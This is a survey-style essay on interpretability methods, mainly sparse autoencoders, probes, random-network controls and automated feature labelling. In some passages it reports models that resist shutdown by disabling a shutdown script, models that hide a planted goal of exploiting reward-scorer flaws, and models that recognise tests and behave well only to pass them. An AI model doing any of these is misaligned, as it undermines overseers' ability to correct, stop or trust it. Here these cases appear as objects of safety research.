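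Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree with much of this. They recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs over several tokens. They use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other methods. (The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, is bolder, with a section on what Claude "thinks but doesn't say".)

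In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had decided that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. In another case, the model ignored a calculator rigged to return 492 and gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

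Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works where it is least needed. Researchers can check hypotheses about ordinary behaviour, but they want NLAs mainly for detecting hidden goals, deception and a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. In those cases, they have no record of the truth to check against.

The evidence on awareness of testing partly supports them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The share was lower for real use than for evaluations. It usually fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away.

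Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would pass the same tests. Two details support their objection. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, the measure flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so it can respond to testing as a topic. The researchers also steered at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so more mentions of testing might mean only that the verbaliser could read what they had added.

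But a belief that nobody can observe directly may still be testable. Experimenters could write some prompts that look like a benchmark but clearly come from a real user, and others that look natural but contain a subtle sign of a test. If the state represents a belief about being tested, it should depend on this evidence rather than on the format. They could then suppress the state and check whether the model behaves as it does when it has good reason to think the situation is real. The belief is still unconfirmed because the experiments so far can't separate the explanations.

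Explanations are harder to check when they concern hidden goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent with an NLA could discover the hidden goal without access to the training data, while SAEs gave no reliable help. The researchers could tell that the agent was right because they knew which goal had been planted, but nobody will have a record of a commercial model's hidden goals. Researchers may still find other evidence, as they did in the training data that explained the answers in Russian. The critics' reply is strongest when a goal has left no trace in the data and has not yet affected the model's behaviour.

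### Better access is not an independent check

The experiment with the planted goal also shows how privileged access can conflict with independence. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on invented documents about the flaws it was exploiting. When the NLA's explanations mentioned those flaws, the information may have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. The source may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters to someone who wants to know what caused a particular answer. That person could learn more by giving the same verbaliser activations from a version of the model without the planted goal. If the explanations still mentioned the flaws, the information would be coming from the verbaliser's weights.

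Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment in which people had a similar problem. Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for their reasons. Many participants didn't notice, and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Although nobody was better placed than the participants to know what they had chosen, their explanations were wrong, and the experimenters could tell only because they had kept their own record of each choice.

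A copy of a model may be the best source of explanations of that model, as Li and colleagues found. Researchers can therefore expect more good hypotheses from the copy, but they still need a test whose result it doesn't supply. In the patching task, the explainer predicts that the answer will change from "France" to "Italy", and the experimenter checks this by patching the target and reading its answer. A claim that a state softens bad news can't be tested this way until someone works out what the model should write when that state is suppressed.

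## The case for judging explanations by their use

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by choosing the test before they have an explanation. They pick a task with its own measure of success, such as detecting harmful requests, and check whether looking inside the model helps. On this view, whether an explanation is circular matters less than whether the method behind it achieves something that simpler methods can't.

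Neel Nanda and his team argued for this approach in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had hoped to reverse engineer whole networks, a goal they call *ambitious* interpretability, but were disappointed by their own and others' progress. In their *pragmatic* alternative, a researcher starts with a safety goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. She then chooses a *proxy task*, which she can measure on today's models and which should show progress towards the goal. She tries the simplest methods first and develops complicated ones only if those fail.

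Their leading example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not give them a better direction.

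### How an outside task breaks the circle

Researchers who judge an SAE by its reconstruction error, or a label by more passages like the ones that suggested it, are testing it with the material they used to make it. Detecting harmful requests is a test an SAE could easily fail, because whether a request is harmful depends on the request and not on the SAE. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, looked for a task that someone could describe "without making any reference to interpretability".

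Nanda's team apply the same rule to claims about single features. Suppose a researcher finds an SAE entry that affects the output and is most active on passages about tests. The team consider this weaker evidence than finding that a direction made from prompts about tests makes a model blackmail people more often. Researchers can count blackmail attempts without accepting a theory of features.

The team learned this from their own work on SAEs in 2024. They spent much of it lowering the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. They succeeded, but didn't know what a lower but nonzero error implied about the SAE's usefulness. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

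### SAE features against ordinary probes

Smith and colleagues made a prediction that an outside task could refute. They expected a probe restricted to a few readable SAE entries to do better on unfamiliar examples than a linear probe on the full activation. The full probe can use every number in the activation, so it can pick up patterns that fit the training examples by accident, and the restricted probe should have less opportunity to do this.

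They tested this on requests to Google's Gemma 2 model, using about 4,000 for training and about 3,900 unfamiliar ones for testing. The probe had to detect harmful intent even when a request included a *jailbreak*, text meant to trick a model into complying. It also had to accept harmless requests that look harmful, such as one that quotes a dangerous instruction and asks only how many words it contains. The test requests came from different collections than the training requests and used different jailbreaks.

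Smith and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE entry could fit even the training examples. Probes with about twenty entries fitted them but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Retraining the SAE on conversations closed only about half of this gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

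A single task may not suit a method, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. For each question, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. The ordinary probes used five methods, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

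With so many SAEs, one would probably win on any test by luck. To guard against this, the researchers chose the best method for each question using one set of examples and scored it on another. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of data, an SAE probe came first on 14 of the 113 questions, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. The researchers then tried conditions where they expected readable features to help.

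| Condition | How they created it | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unequal classes | Between 5% and 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong answers | Up to half the training answers flipped | No average improvement |
| Unfamiliar test data | Eight datasets, some in another language | Often worse |

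In the last two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, because the examples they would have used to choose a method were no longer reliable. In one task with unfamiliar data, the probes had to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". Of the eight SAE entries most useful in training, one was labeled as relating to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the living-room entry raised the score by 0.024, so the SAE's readable entries had picked up accidental patterns too.

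### Steering towards a chosen language

SAEs have also done badly at steering. Smith and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, as a negative result. Lamsiyah and colleagues report scores from CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark. Its task, making a Llama model answer in a chosen language, is close to the Arabic example. The simplest method subtracts one average activation from another to get a direction for the language. It scored 84.5 on a combined measure of answering in the right language and staying relevant, while the same calculation on SAE entries scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole difference.

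An Arabic entry could therefore have an accurate label and still be a poor way to make a model write Arabic. Someone who only wants Arabic output should use the subtraction.

### Where SAEs have helped

The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues also includes positive results from 2026. Kim and colleagues improved a search system's performance across languages by using an SAE to remove information about language from the numerical summaries of texts that the system compares. Other gains depend heavily on the test. For sentiment circuits in a small Gemma model, the improvement was 37 points with one wording of the prompt and 3 points with another. Nanda's team mention a study in which SAEs detected personal information better than ordinary probes, but not when all the data was in English.

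The best argument for SAEs is that researchers can look through an SAE's entries and find concepts they hadn't thought of, and so couldn't have trained a probe for. Researchers studying why models hallucinate found entries that seemed to be active only when the prompt mentioned a person or thing the model had learned facts about. Steering with these entries made the model give made-up answers where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their own data this way. An entry for question marks separated harmful from harmless requests very well, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before comparing the probes, and the corrections may have helped the linear probe win.

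Simpler methods can sometimes lead to the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe. In another exercise, teams used SAEs and other tools to find a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. But the teams also had the training data, including some obviously suspicious documents, and Nanda's team note that some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search".

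Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded that SAEs are powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. SAEs used for discovery play much the same role as natural language autoencoders, which also suggest hypotheses to test by other means. In this role, a misleading label wastes some time but does no lasting damage, as long as the test doesn't rely on the label.

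### Tools that work for another reason

A tool can succeed at a task even if the explanation that came with it is wrong. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 may have contained something related to bad behaviour as well as awareness of tests, in which case subtracting it could have created the misalignment it seemed to reveal. Nanda's team doubt this happened but list it as a possibility to check. One check would be to subtract the same direction in conversations that the model already takes to be real. If the direction carries only awareness of tests, the model's behaviour there should hardly change.

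The team accept the experiment on invented answers partly because researchers found the direction without reference to refusing to answer, so its effect on refusals was a surprise. Many directions would disrupt a model enough to change how often it outputs "I don't know", and a search for one would probably succeed. A proxy task therefore avoids circularity only if nobody used it to find the feature.

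Failure at a task is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues realised afterwards that even a perfect SAE might have lost to the linear probe, because "harmful intent" may be a vague category that depends on the values of whoever labelled the examples, rather than a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. In that case, the result counts against using SAEs to detect harmful intent, but not against the claim that their entries are real variables of the model.

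The linear probe did best, though it explained nothing. Like the probe for x3 in the small network, it would suit someone who only needs the information, whether or not the model uses it. Ranking methods by usefulness can therefore favour ones that offer no explanation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes this criticism of the whole approach, arguing that interpretability researchers do the extra work of understanding a model but compete with methods that skip it, so work survives for scoring well rather than for producing understanding.

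Nanda's team reply that a proxy task can itself be about understanding, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. They did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation passed a causal test without anyone looking inside the model, although it doesn't explain how the model weighs instructions. It also has limits, because another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

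### The reply from ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to changing a program's settings until it works, without knowing why it works now or when it will break again. Future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, so Gao wants researchers to know enough to at least foresee when a safety method will fail. He also thinks looking inside a model will be most useful when its behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example about whether it is scheming.

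Gao agrees that a field needs tests its researchers can fail, but thinks ambitious interpretability already has them. Researchers can test labels by predicting each feature's activity from its label alone, putting the predictions into the model, and measuring how much worse the model becomes. They can test a circuit with causal scrubbing. These tests are more independent than reconstruction error, because nobody fits the label or the circuit to the result. They also measure how much of the model's behaviour an explanation accounts for, unlike a test of usefulness. Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers must use weaker ones for now.

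One reader asked what ambitious interpretability aims to achieve. No person could keep everything in a large model in mind, and even a complete answer to one question about it would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere. The reader saw little difference between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability if the goal is only to give better-supported answers than other methods do. In that case, the two approaches differ mostly in how long to work on a method before expecting results. Nanda's team aim for signs of progress within two weeks, while Gao thinks fully understanding a model as small as GPT-1 would be worthwhile because it would help researchers understand GPT-2.

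### Whether a short explanation exists

Earlier researchers had tried to quantify how much their explanations left out. The participants in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discussed *induction heads*, attention heads that detect when a phrase is repeating and predict that it will continue as before. They estimated that code that does exactly this would recover only 10–20% of the performance a model loses without such a head. For the best-explained head they knew of, the figure was 77%, or 30–40% with a more specific explanation.

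The sceptic in the dialogue wanted an explanation to recover about 99% of a model's performance. By a rough estimate, an explanation that loses just 2% of GPT-4's performance describes a model no better than GPT-3.5, so the missing part might contain everything that makes GPT-4 worth worrying about. The defender replied that larger models do much better in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere, and that an explanation of those places could be useful even if it was incomplete.

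In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the missing part can ever be made small. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If a model could be compressed that much, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far simpler one in the first place. A summary could keep the main patterns but would lose the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise. As evidence, they cite a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. After months of work, researchers found components that seemed to perform one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

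This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but researchers usually want to explain a single behaviour. Claude's steps from Dallas to Austin fit in a sentence, even though that sentence isn't enough to build a simpler Claude. Bushnaq's reply to Segerie also applies, since a network that works on new text must have learned something more compact than a list of answers. Nanda's team take a middle position. They think networks have some readable structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, along with many messy rules of thumb that also affect performance, and they are willing to leave those rules unexplained.

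Hendrycks and Hiscott propose studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems without following each molecule. They point out that a model often keeps most of its behaviour after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that its organisation matters more than any single part. Researchers have already used such patterns to make models more honest and harder to trick. But this approach can also fail in unusual cases. A direction that makes a model more honest on every prompt researchers have tried may not work on an untried one. To predict when it will fail, they would need to know more about why it works.

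## Do recovered features belong to the network, the data or the method?

To predict when a feature will stop working, researchers need to know where it came from. They find features by fitting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to one network's activations on one collection of text, using a loss they chose. The network, the text or the loss could each be responsible for a feature. If the text or the loss is responsible, the feature isn't evidence of a variable in the network, however accurate its label. Researchers can investigate this by changing one of the three, for example by giving the network random weights, and checking whether the results change too.

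### Patterns in the data that the network ignores

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguish features of the activations, which help describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. They argue that a method that uses only one layer's activations is likely to find features of the activations. An activation is a transformed input, so it can retain input regularities that the network never learned to use.

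In their simplest example, a network computes something from two numbers, x and y. Every point (x, y) in the data happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. A researcher who studies the activations will find the curve and may conclude that the network has learned it.

The same thing can happen with an SAE and the network of three hidden units, whose output is h1 − 2h2. Suppose that in the researcher's sample, x3 is 1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1. The hidden activation is then (0, 0, 0) when every input is 0, (1, 0, 0) when only one of x1 and x2 is 1, and (2, 1, 1) when all three inputs are 1. An SAE with one column along (1, 0, 0) and another along (2, 1, 1) reconstructs all of these exactly, using at most one nonzero entry at a time. The researcher would label the second column "all three inputs are on", and might report that the network has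 a variable for this.

She then collects a new sample in which x3 varies independently. An SAE with three columns can reconstruct every activation exactly, and the penalty is lowest when the columns lie along (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The "all three" column came from a coincidence in the first sample and has now disappeared, although no weight in the network has changed. Training the SAE could not reveal the coincidence, because the SAE's loss does not depend on the network's output. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that in real models too, the features an SAE finds depend heavily on its training data.

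A network's own computations can also create patterns that it doesn't use. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer of ten neurons that together approximate x². The next step uses only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the one that adds the neurons up to give x². An SAE trained on the ten activations would return several directions, probably none of them the right one. In this small example, a researcher could find the right direction by looking at the output weights, and a reader who tried the example recovered it from the output's gradients. But in a layer that computes thousands of functions using shared neurons, the unused directions might look interpretable and seem related to some task without matching the direction the network uses.

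Several readers thought the argument didn't fully support its title. One said that researchers can test whether the network uses a feature by intervening on it. The reply was that this gives some evidence, but a direction that is merely close to the one the network uses might also pass the test. Another reader objected that the weights can't be enough either, because identical weights might be safe on one kind of problem and unsafe on another. This is a good reason to use data when deciding what a variable stands for, but not when deciding which variables the network has.

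### What a probe learns by itself

Researchers who trained probes ran into a similar problem earlier. A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success may reflect its own training rather than what the network computed. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure this. If the real task is to identify each word's part of speech, the control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for example. The network can't have learned these assignments, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them, using the activations only to tell which word is which.

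Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its *selectivity*. Suppose two probes both score 95% on the real task, but one scores 90% on the control task and the other 60%. Their selectivities are 5 and 35 points. The first probe is good at memorising words, so its 95% is weaker evidence that the activations represent parts of speech. Even high selectivity doesn't establish that the network uses the information, and a perfectly selective probe could be reading a signal like h3.

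A control task replaces the answers but leaves the network as it is. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that early probing studies also kept the answers and randomised the network, and found that probes could still do surprisingly well on its representations.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing from data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. One version was the model before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token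 at the input. As a control that ought to fail, they also used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

They sampled 100 entries from each SAE and had Meta's Llama-3.1-70B write a label for each one. To score a label, they gave Llama passages with some tokens marked and had it use the label to judge whether the entry was active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

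In the largest Pythia model, the label scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar. In the smallest model, the randomised versions had relatively low label scores. This agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

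A random network may have readable features because text already has the kind of structure that SAEs are designed to find, since any particular word is absent from most passages. Suppose an input is a weighted sum of a few directions, written Dz, where z is mostly zeros. A layer that multiplies it by a random matrix W produces WDz, which has the same few coefficients but new directions. An SAE may be able to find these directions as well as it could find the old ones. Real layers also apply functions such as ReLU, which may add structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed plain noise through a small random network of this kind, an SAE could describe the output with fewer active entries than it needed for the noise. They don't know whether large random models mostly preserve the structure of the text or add to it.

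Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones, the *entropy* of each entry's activity over different tokens. An entry that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't increase in the same way. Many of the entries from random networks therefore respond to one or a few tokens. Such entries are easy to label, because anyone who knows that an entry responds only to the word "serendipitous" can predict exactly when it will be active. A feature can therefore get a high label score because it is simple.

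Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that an SAE may describe a random network correctly, since passing words along in scrambled form is a kind of computation. The result may also depend on the data. In an earlier study of networks that process chess games, SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a rare word often corresponds to a concept, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare in the same way.

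### Testing a finding against chance

Méloux and colleagues want comparisons like these to become formal statistical tests. Their paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many tiny regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

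Méloux and colleagues ran their own version of the salmon experiment on a BERT model with random weights. They gave the model 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted which it was better than chance.

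The comparison with the salmon is inexact because a dead salmon's brain contains no information about the photographs, whereas a random BERT receives words like "awful" and "superb" and passes them on in scrambled form. A probe can learn to recognise them, so it may still succeed even after we correct for the number of tests. That success would not show that BERT had learned about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues also think that interpretability's problem is more fundamental than the one in the salmon study.

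Their remedy is to repeat the analysis on copies of the same architecture with random weights. For example, if a probe scores higher on the trained network than on each of 99 randomised copies, a result this good would occur only about one time in a hundred if training made no difference. When Méloux and colleagues applied a test of this kind to probing, it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

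They call passing this test "a very low bar", because almost any trained network differs from a random one in many ways, and they want researchers to consider more meaningful alternatives. To test the Arabic feature, for instance, a researcher could train the same architecture on text without Arabic. If an SAE on that network still had an entry active on Arabic text, the entry could be marking unfamiliar characters. Finding such an entry for the original network would then be poor evidence that the network had learned anything about Arabic.

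### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network alone and randomised parts of the SAE. Most of their tests used a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters and SAEs with 73,728 entries. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the dictionary's columns stay at their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns what to do with them.
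- With a *frozen encoder*, a random combination of the activation's numbers determines what each entry responds to. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the columns can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.

In one SAE design, the fully trained version explained 85% of the variance in the activations, the soft-frozen version 79%, and versions with a frozen decoder or encoder about 60%. For another design, a language model used the labels to predict which passages would activate each entry. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of the entries had labels that led to correct predictions more than 70% of the time.

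Korznikov and colleagues also tested editing by copying the values of selected entries from "Tokyo" into "Paris". They wanted the model to place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. On a measure that combines the two aims, ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, SAEs with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, and soft-frozen ones reached 0.78. A training procedure chose which entries to copy, so that selection may account for part of every score.

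Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is mostly true of the soft-frozen version, whose columns are not fully random. A column of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a column can start out nearly perpendicular to a useful direction and end up pointing substantially towards it. The success of this version is evidence that an SAE can do well without moving its columns far, but the directions it learned may still be meaningful.

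The versions with a fully frozen part are a fairer test, and they did clearly worse than fully trained SAEs at reconstruction and editing. They came much closer at detecting a property, such as a text's language or sentiment, from a single SAE entry. At one level of sparsity, the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of entries, since some of the tens of thousands will track almost any property by chance. Finding one entry that predicts whether a text is in Arabic is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the network's own variable for Arabic.

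In another experiment, they tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of columns and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them recovered only 3. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

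SAEs can therefore recover the right directions, but researchers can't tell from the reconstruction score whether they have. In the second setting, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Recovery may also depend on hyperparameters whose right values nobody knows in advance for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a different artificial test, with 128 directions, in which a top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 entries per input and 23.4% when it kept 50.

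Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. If a new kind of SAE clearly outperformed its own frozen versions, they would count that as stronger evidence that it had learned real features.

### Different runs and different sizes

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if their training starts from different random numbers (Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). If an SAE's dictionary listed the network's variables, we would expect both SAEs to produce the same list. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that the features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A feature in a small dictionary may split into several in a larger one, and a feature in a large dictionary may be a combination of features from a smaller one. They concluded that SAEs do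 not find "canonical units of analysis".

Two different dictionaries can both fit the data perfectly. The earlier example had perpendicular directions for Arabic and for news reports, here called a and n. If every news report in the sample is in Arabic, one dictionary might have columns along a and n, and another along a and a + n. Both reconstruct every activation and span the same plane, so researchers could be confident about the plane without knowing which directions within it the network uses. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which individual features varied between training runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

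In the second dictionary, the a column is labelled "Arabic text" but is inactive on Arabic news reports because the a + n column handles them. Researchers call this *absorption*. Someone who monitored the "Arabic text" column would miss all the Arabic news. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn that an inactive column is not evidence that the information it represents is missing.

Smith's example of coloured shapes shows how a larger dictionary can describe a model less accurately. Suppose a model represents pictures using six directions, three for the colours red, blue and green and three for circles, triangles and squares. An SAE with six columns can use one for each direction, so a red square needs two entries. An SAE with nine columns can use one for each combination of colour and shape, so a red square needs only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, but one merged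 entry has a lower penalty than two separate ones, as it did for Arabic news reports. The loss therefore favours the nine combinations over the six directions the model uses.

Chughtai and Bushnaq discuss a smaller version with two colours and two shapes. They doubt that adjusting the sparsity penalty would solve the problem, but they don't think SAEs always learn combinations. If each input contained three colours and three shapes in every combination, a dictionary of combinations would need nine active entries, while a dictionary of separate colours and shapes would need only six. They argue that the sparser dictionary need not be the one the model uses, and that nobody can tell which one it uses from a single layer's activations.

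A researcher could find out which dictionary the network uses by examining later layers. A later unit that responds to red needs one connection from the dictionary of six but three from the dictionary of nine, where red circles, red triangles and red squares have separate columns. The simpler connections would be evidence for the dictionary of six. There may be no single right answer, since one part of a network could use colour while another uses the combination "red square".

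One reader thought the difference hardly mattered, because people could learn from either dictionary that the model represents red things and squares. Chughtai and Bushnaq's side replied that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which represent the activations without any error. Researchers could in principle work out the model's features from the neurons by studying what later layers do with them, but a decomposition is supposed to make that unnecessary. The reader's standard is good enough for finding out which concepts the model represents, but not for explaining how the model uses them.

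Runs may also differ because the network has far more features than an SAE has columns, so each run finds a different selection of real ones. In that case, runs should agree more as the SAEs get more columns, which researchers can check. But agreement would not show that the features belong to the network rather than the data, because both runs use the same text. Two SAEs trained on the same random network might both find a feature for the word "serendipitous".

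### What the controls can decide

When trained and random networks get the same label scores, we can't use the scores to tell whether a feature came from training. But equal scores don't mean that every feature in the trained network is spurious. Two networks can have the same average over 100 entries even when the entries are very different, as Heap and colleagues found when they measured entropy. Researchers making a claim about one feature should therefore test that feature, not the average.

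The Arabic feature would probably pass such a test. If a network's embeddings and weights are all random, nothing makes it represent two Arabic words more alike than an Arabic word and an English one, so an SAE is unlikely to find an entry that is active on Arabic words in general. A researcher could train SAEs on several randomised copies, some of which keep the trained embeddings, and look for an entry that separates Arabic from other text as well as entry 4,817 does. If she found one only in the copies with trained embeddings, she could conclude that training had produced the distinction but that the later layers merely passed it on. If she found none in any copy, the trained layers must also have contributed something.

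She would then know where the feature came from, but not how the network recognises Arabic. In the network of three hidden units, the SAE trained on the second sample has a column along (1, 0, 0). The column along (2, 1, 0) accounts for 2h2 of h1, so the entry for the (1, 0, 0) column has the value h1 − 2h2. A network with random weights would rarely have such an entry, and every run that reached the lowest loss with three columns would find it, so by these tests the entry belongs to the network. But h1 − 2h2 is also the network's output, so the SAE has recovered the "exactly one" feature, which only restates what the network does.

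## Do the labels on features say what the features do?

A feature can belong to the network and still have the wrong label. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features for a single layer, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another check them.

### How a model writes and scores a label

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the automated procedure in 2023, using neurons from GPT-2. Other researchers soon applied it to SAEs.

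1. A language model, the *writer*, labels a neuron from the passages that activate it most.
2. A second model, the *scorer*, reads the label and some further passages, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Suppose we label the network of three hidden units this way, showing the writer only the inputs on which each unit is most active. Both h1 and h2 are most active on 110 and 111, where h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so both get the label "x1 and x2 are both on". If the scorer predicts 1 for those two inputs and 0 for the other six, the label gets a perfect score for h2 and about 0.82 for h1, even though h1 is also active when only one of x1 and x2 is on. The label for h3, "x3 is on", also gets a perfect score.

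The label for h1 is wrong because the writer saw only extreme cases, and scoring often repeats the mistake. In a popular variant called *detection*, the scorer has to distinguish the most activating passages from randomly chosen ones. If we test h1's label on 110 and 111 against 000 and 001, it gets every case right. This is hardly an independent test, because it uses the same extremes that suggested the label.

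The writer and scorer may also be the same model. They could apply a vague label such as "slightly formal language" in the same way when a human reader could not apply it. If they learned from much the same text as the network under study, all three may share concepts that people lack. A high score would then be evidence that the models interpret labels in the same way. The same may be true when a copy of a model describes its own activations.

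Even a perfect score concerns only what activates a feature. These three scores don't show that h1 raises the output, h2 lowers it and h3 does nothing. The same gap appears in real models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues found that the neurons Bills and colleagues had labelled lacked causal influence on the concepts named in their labels.

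### A neuron with three meanings

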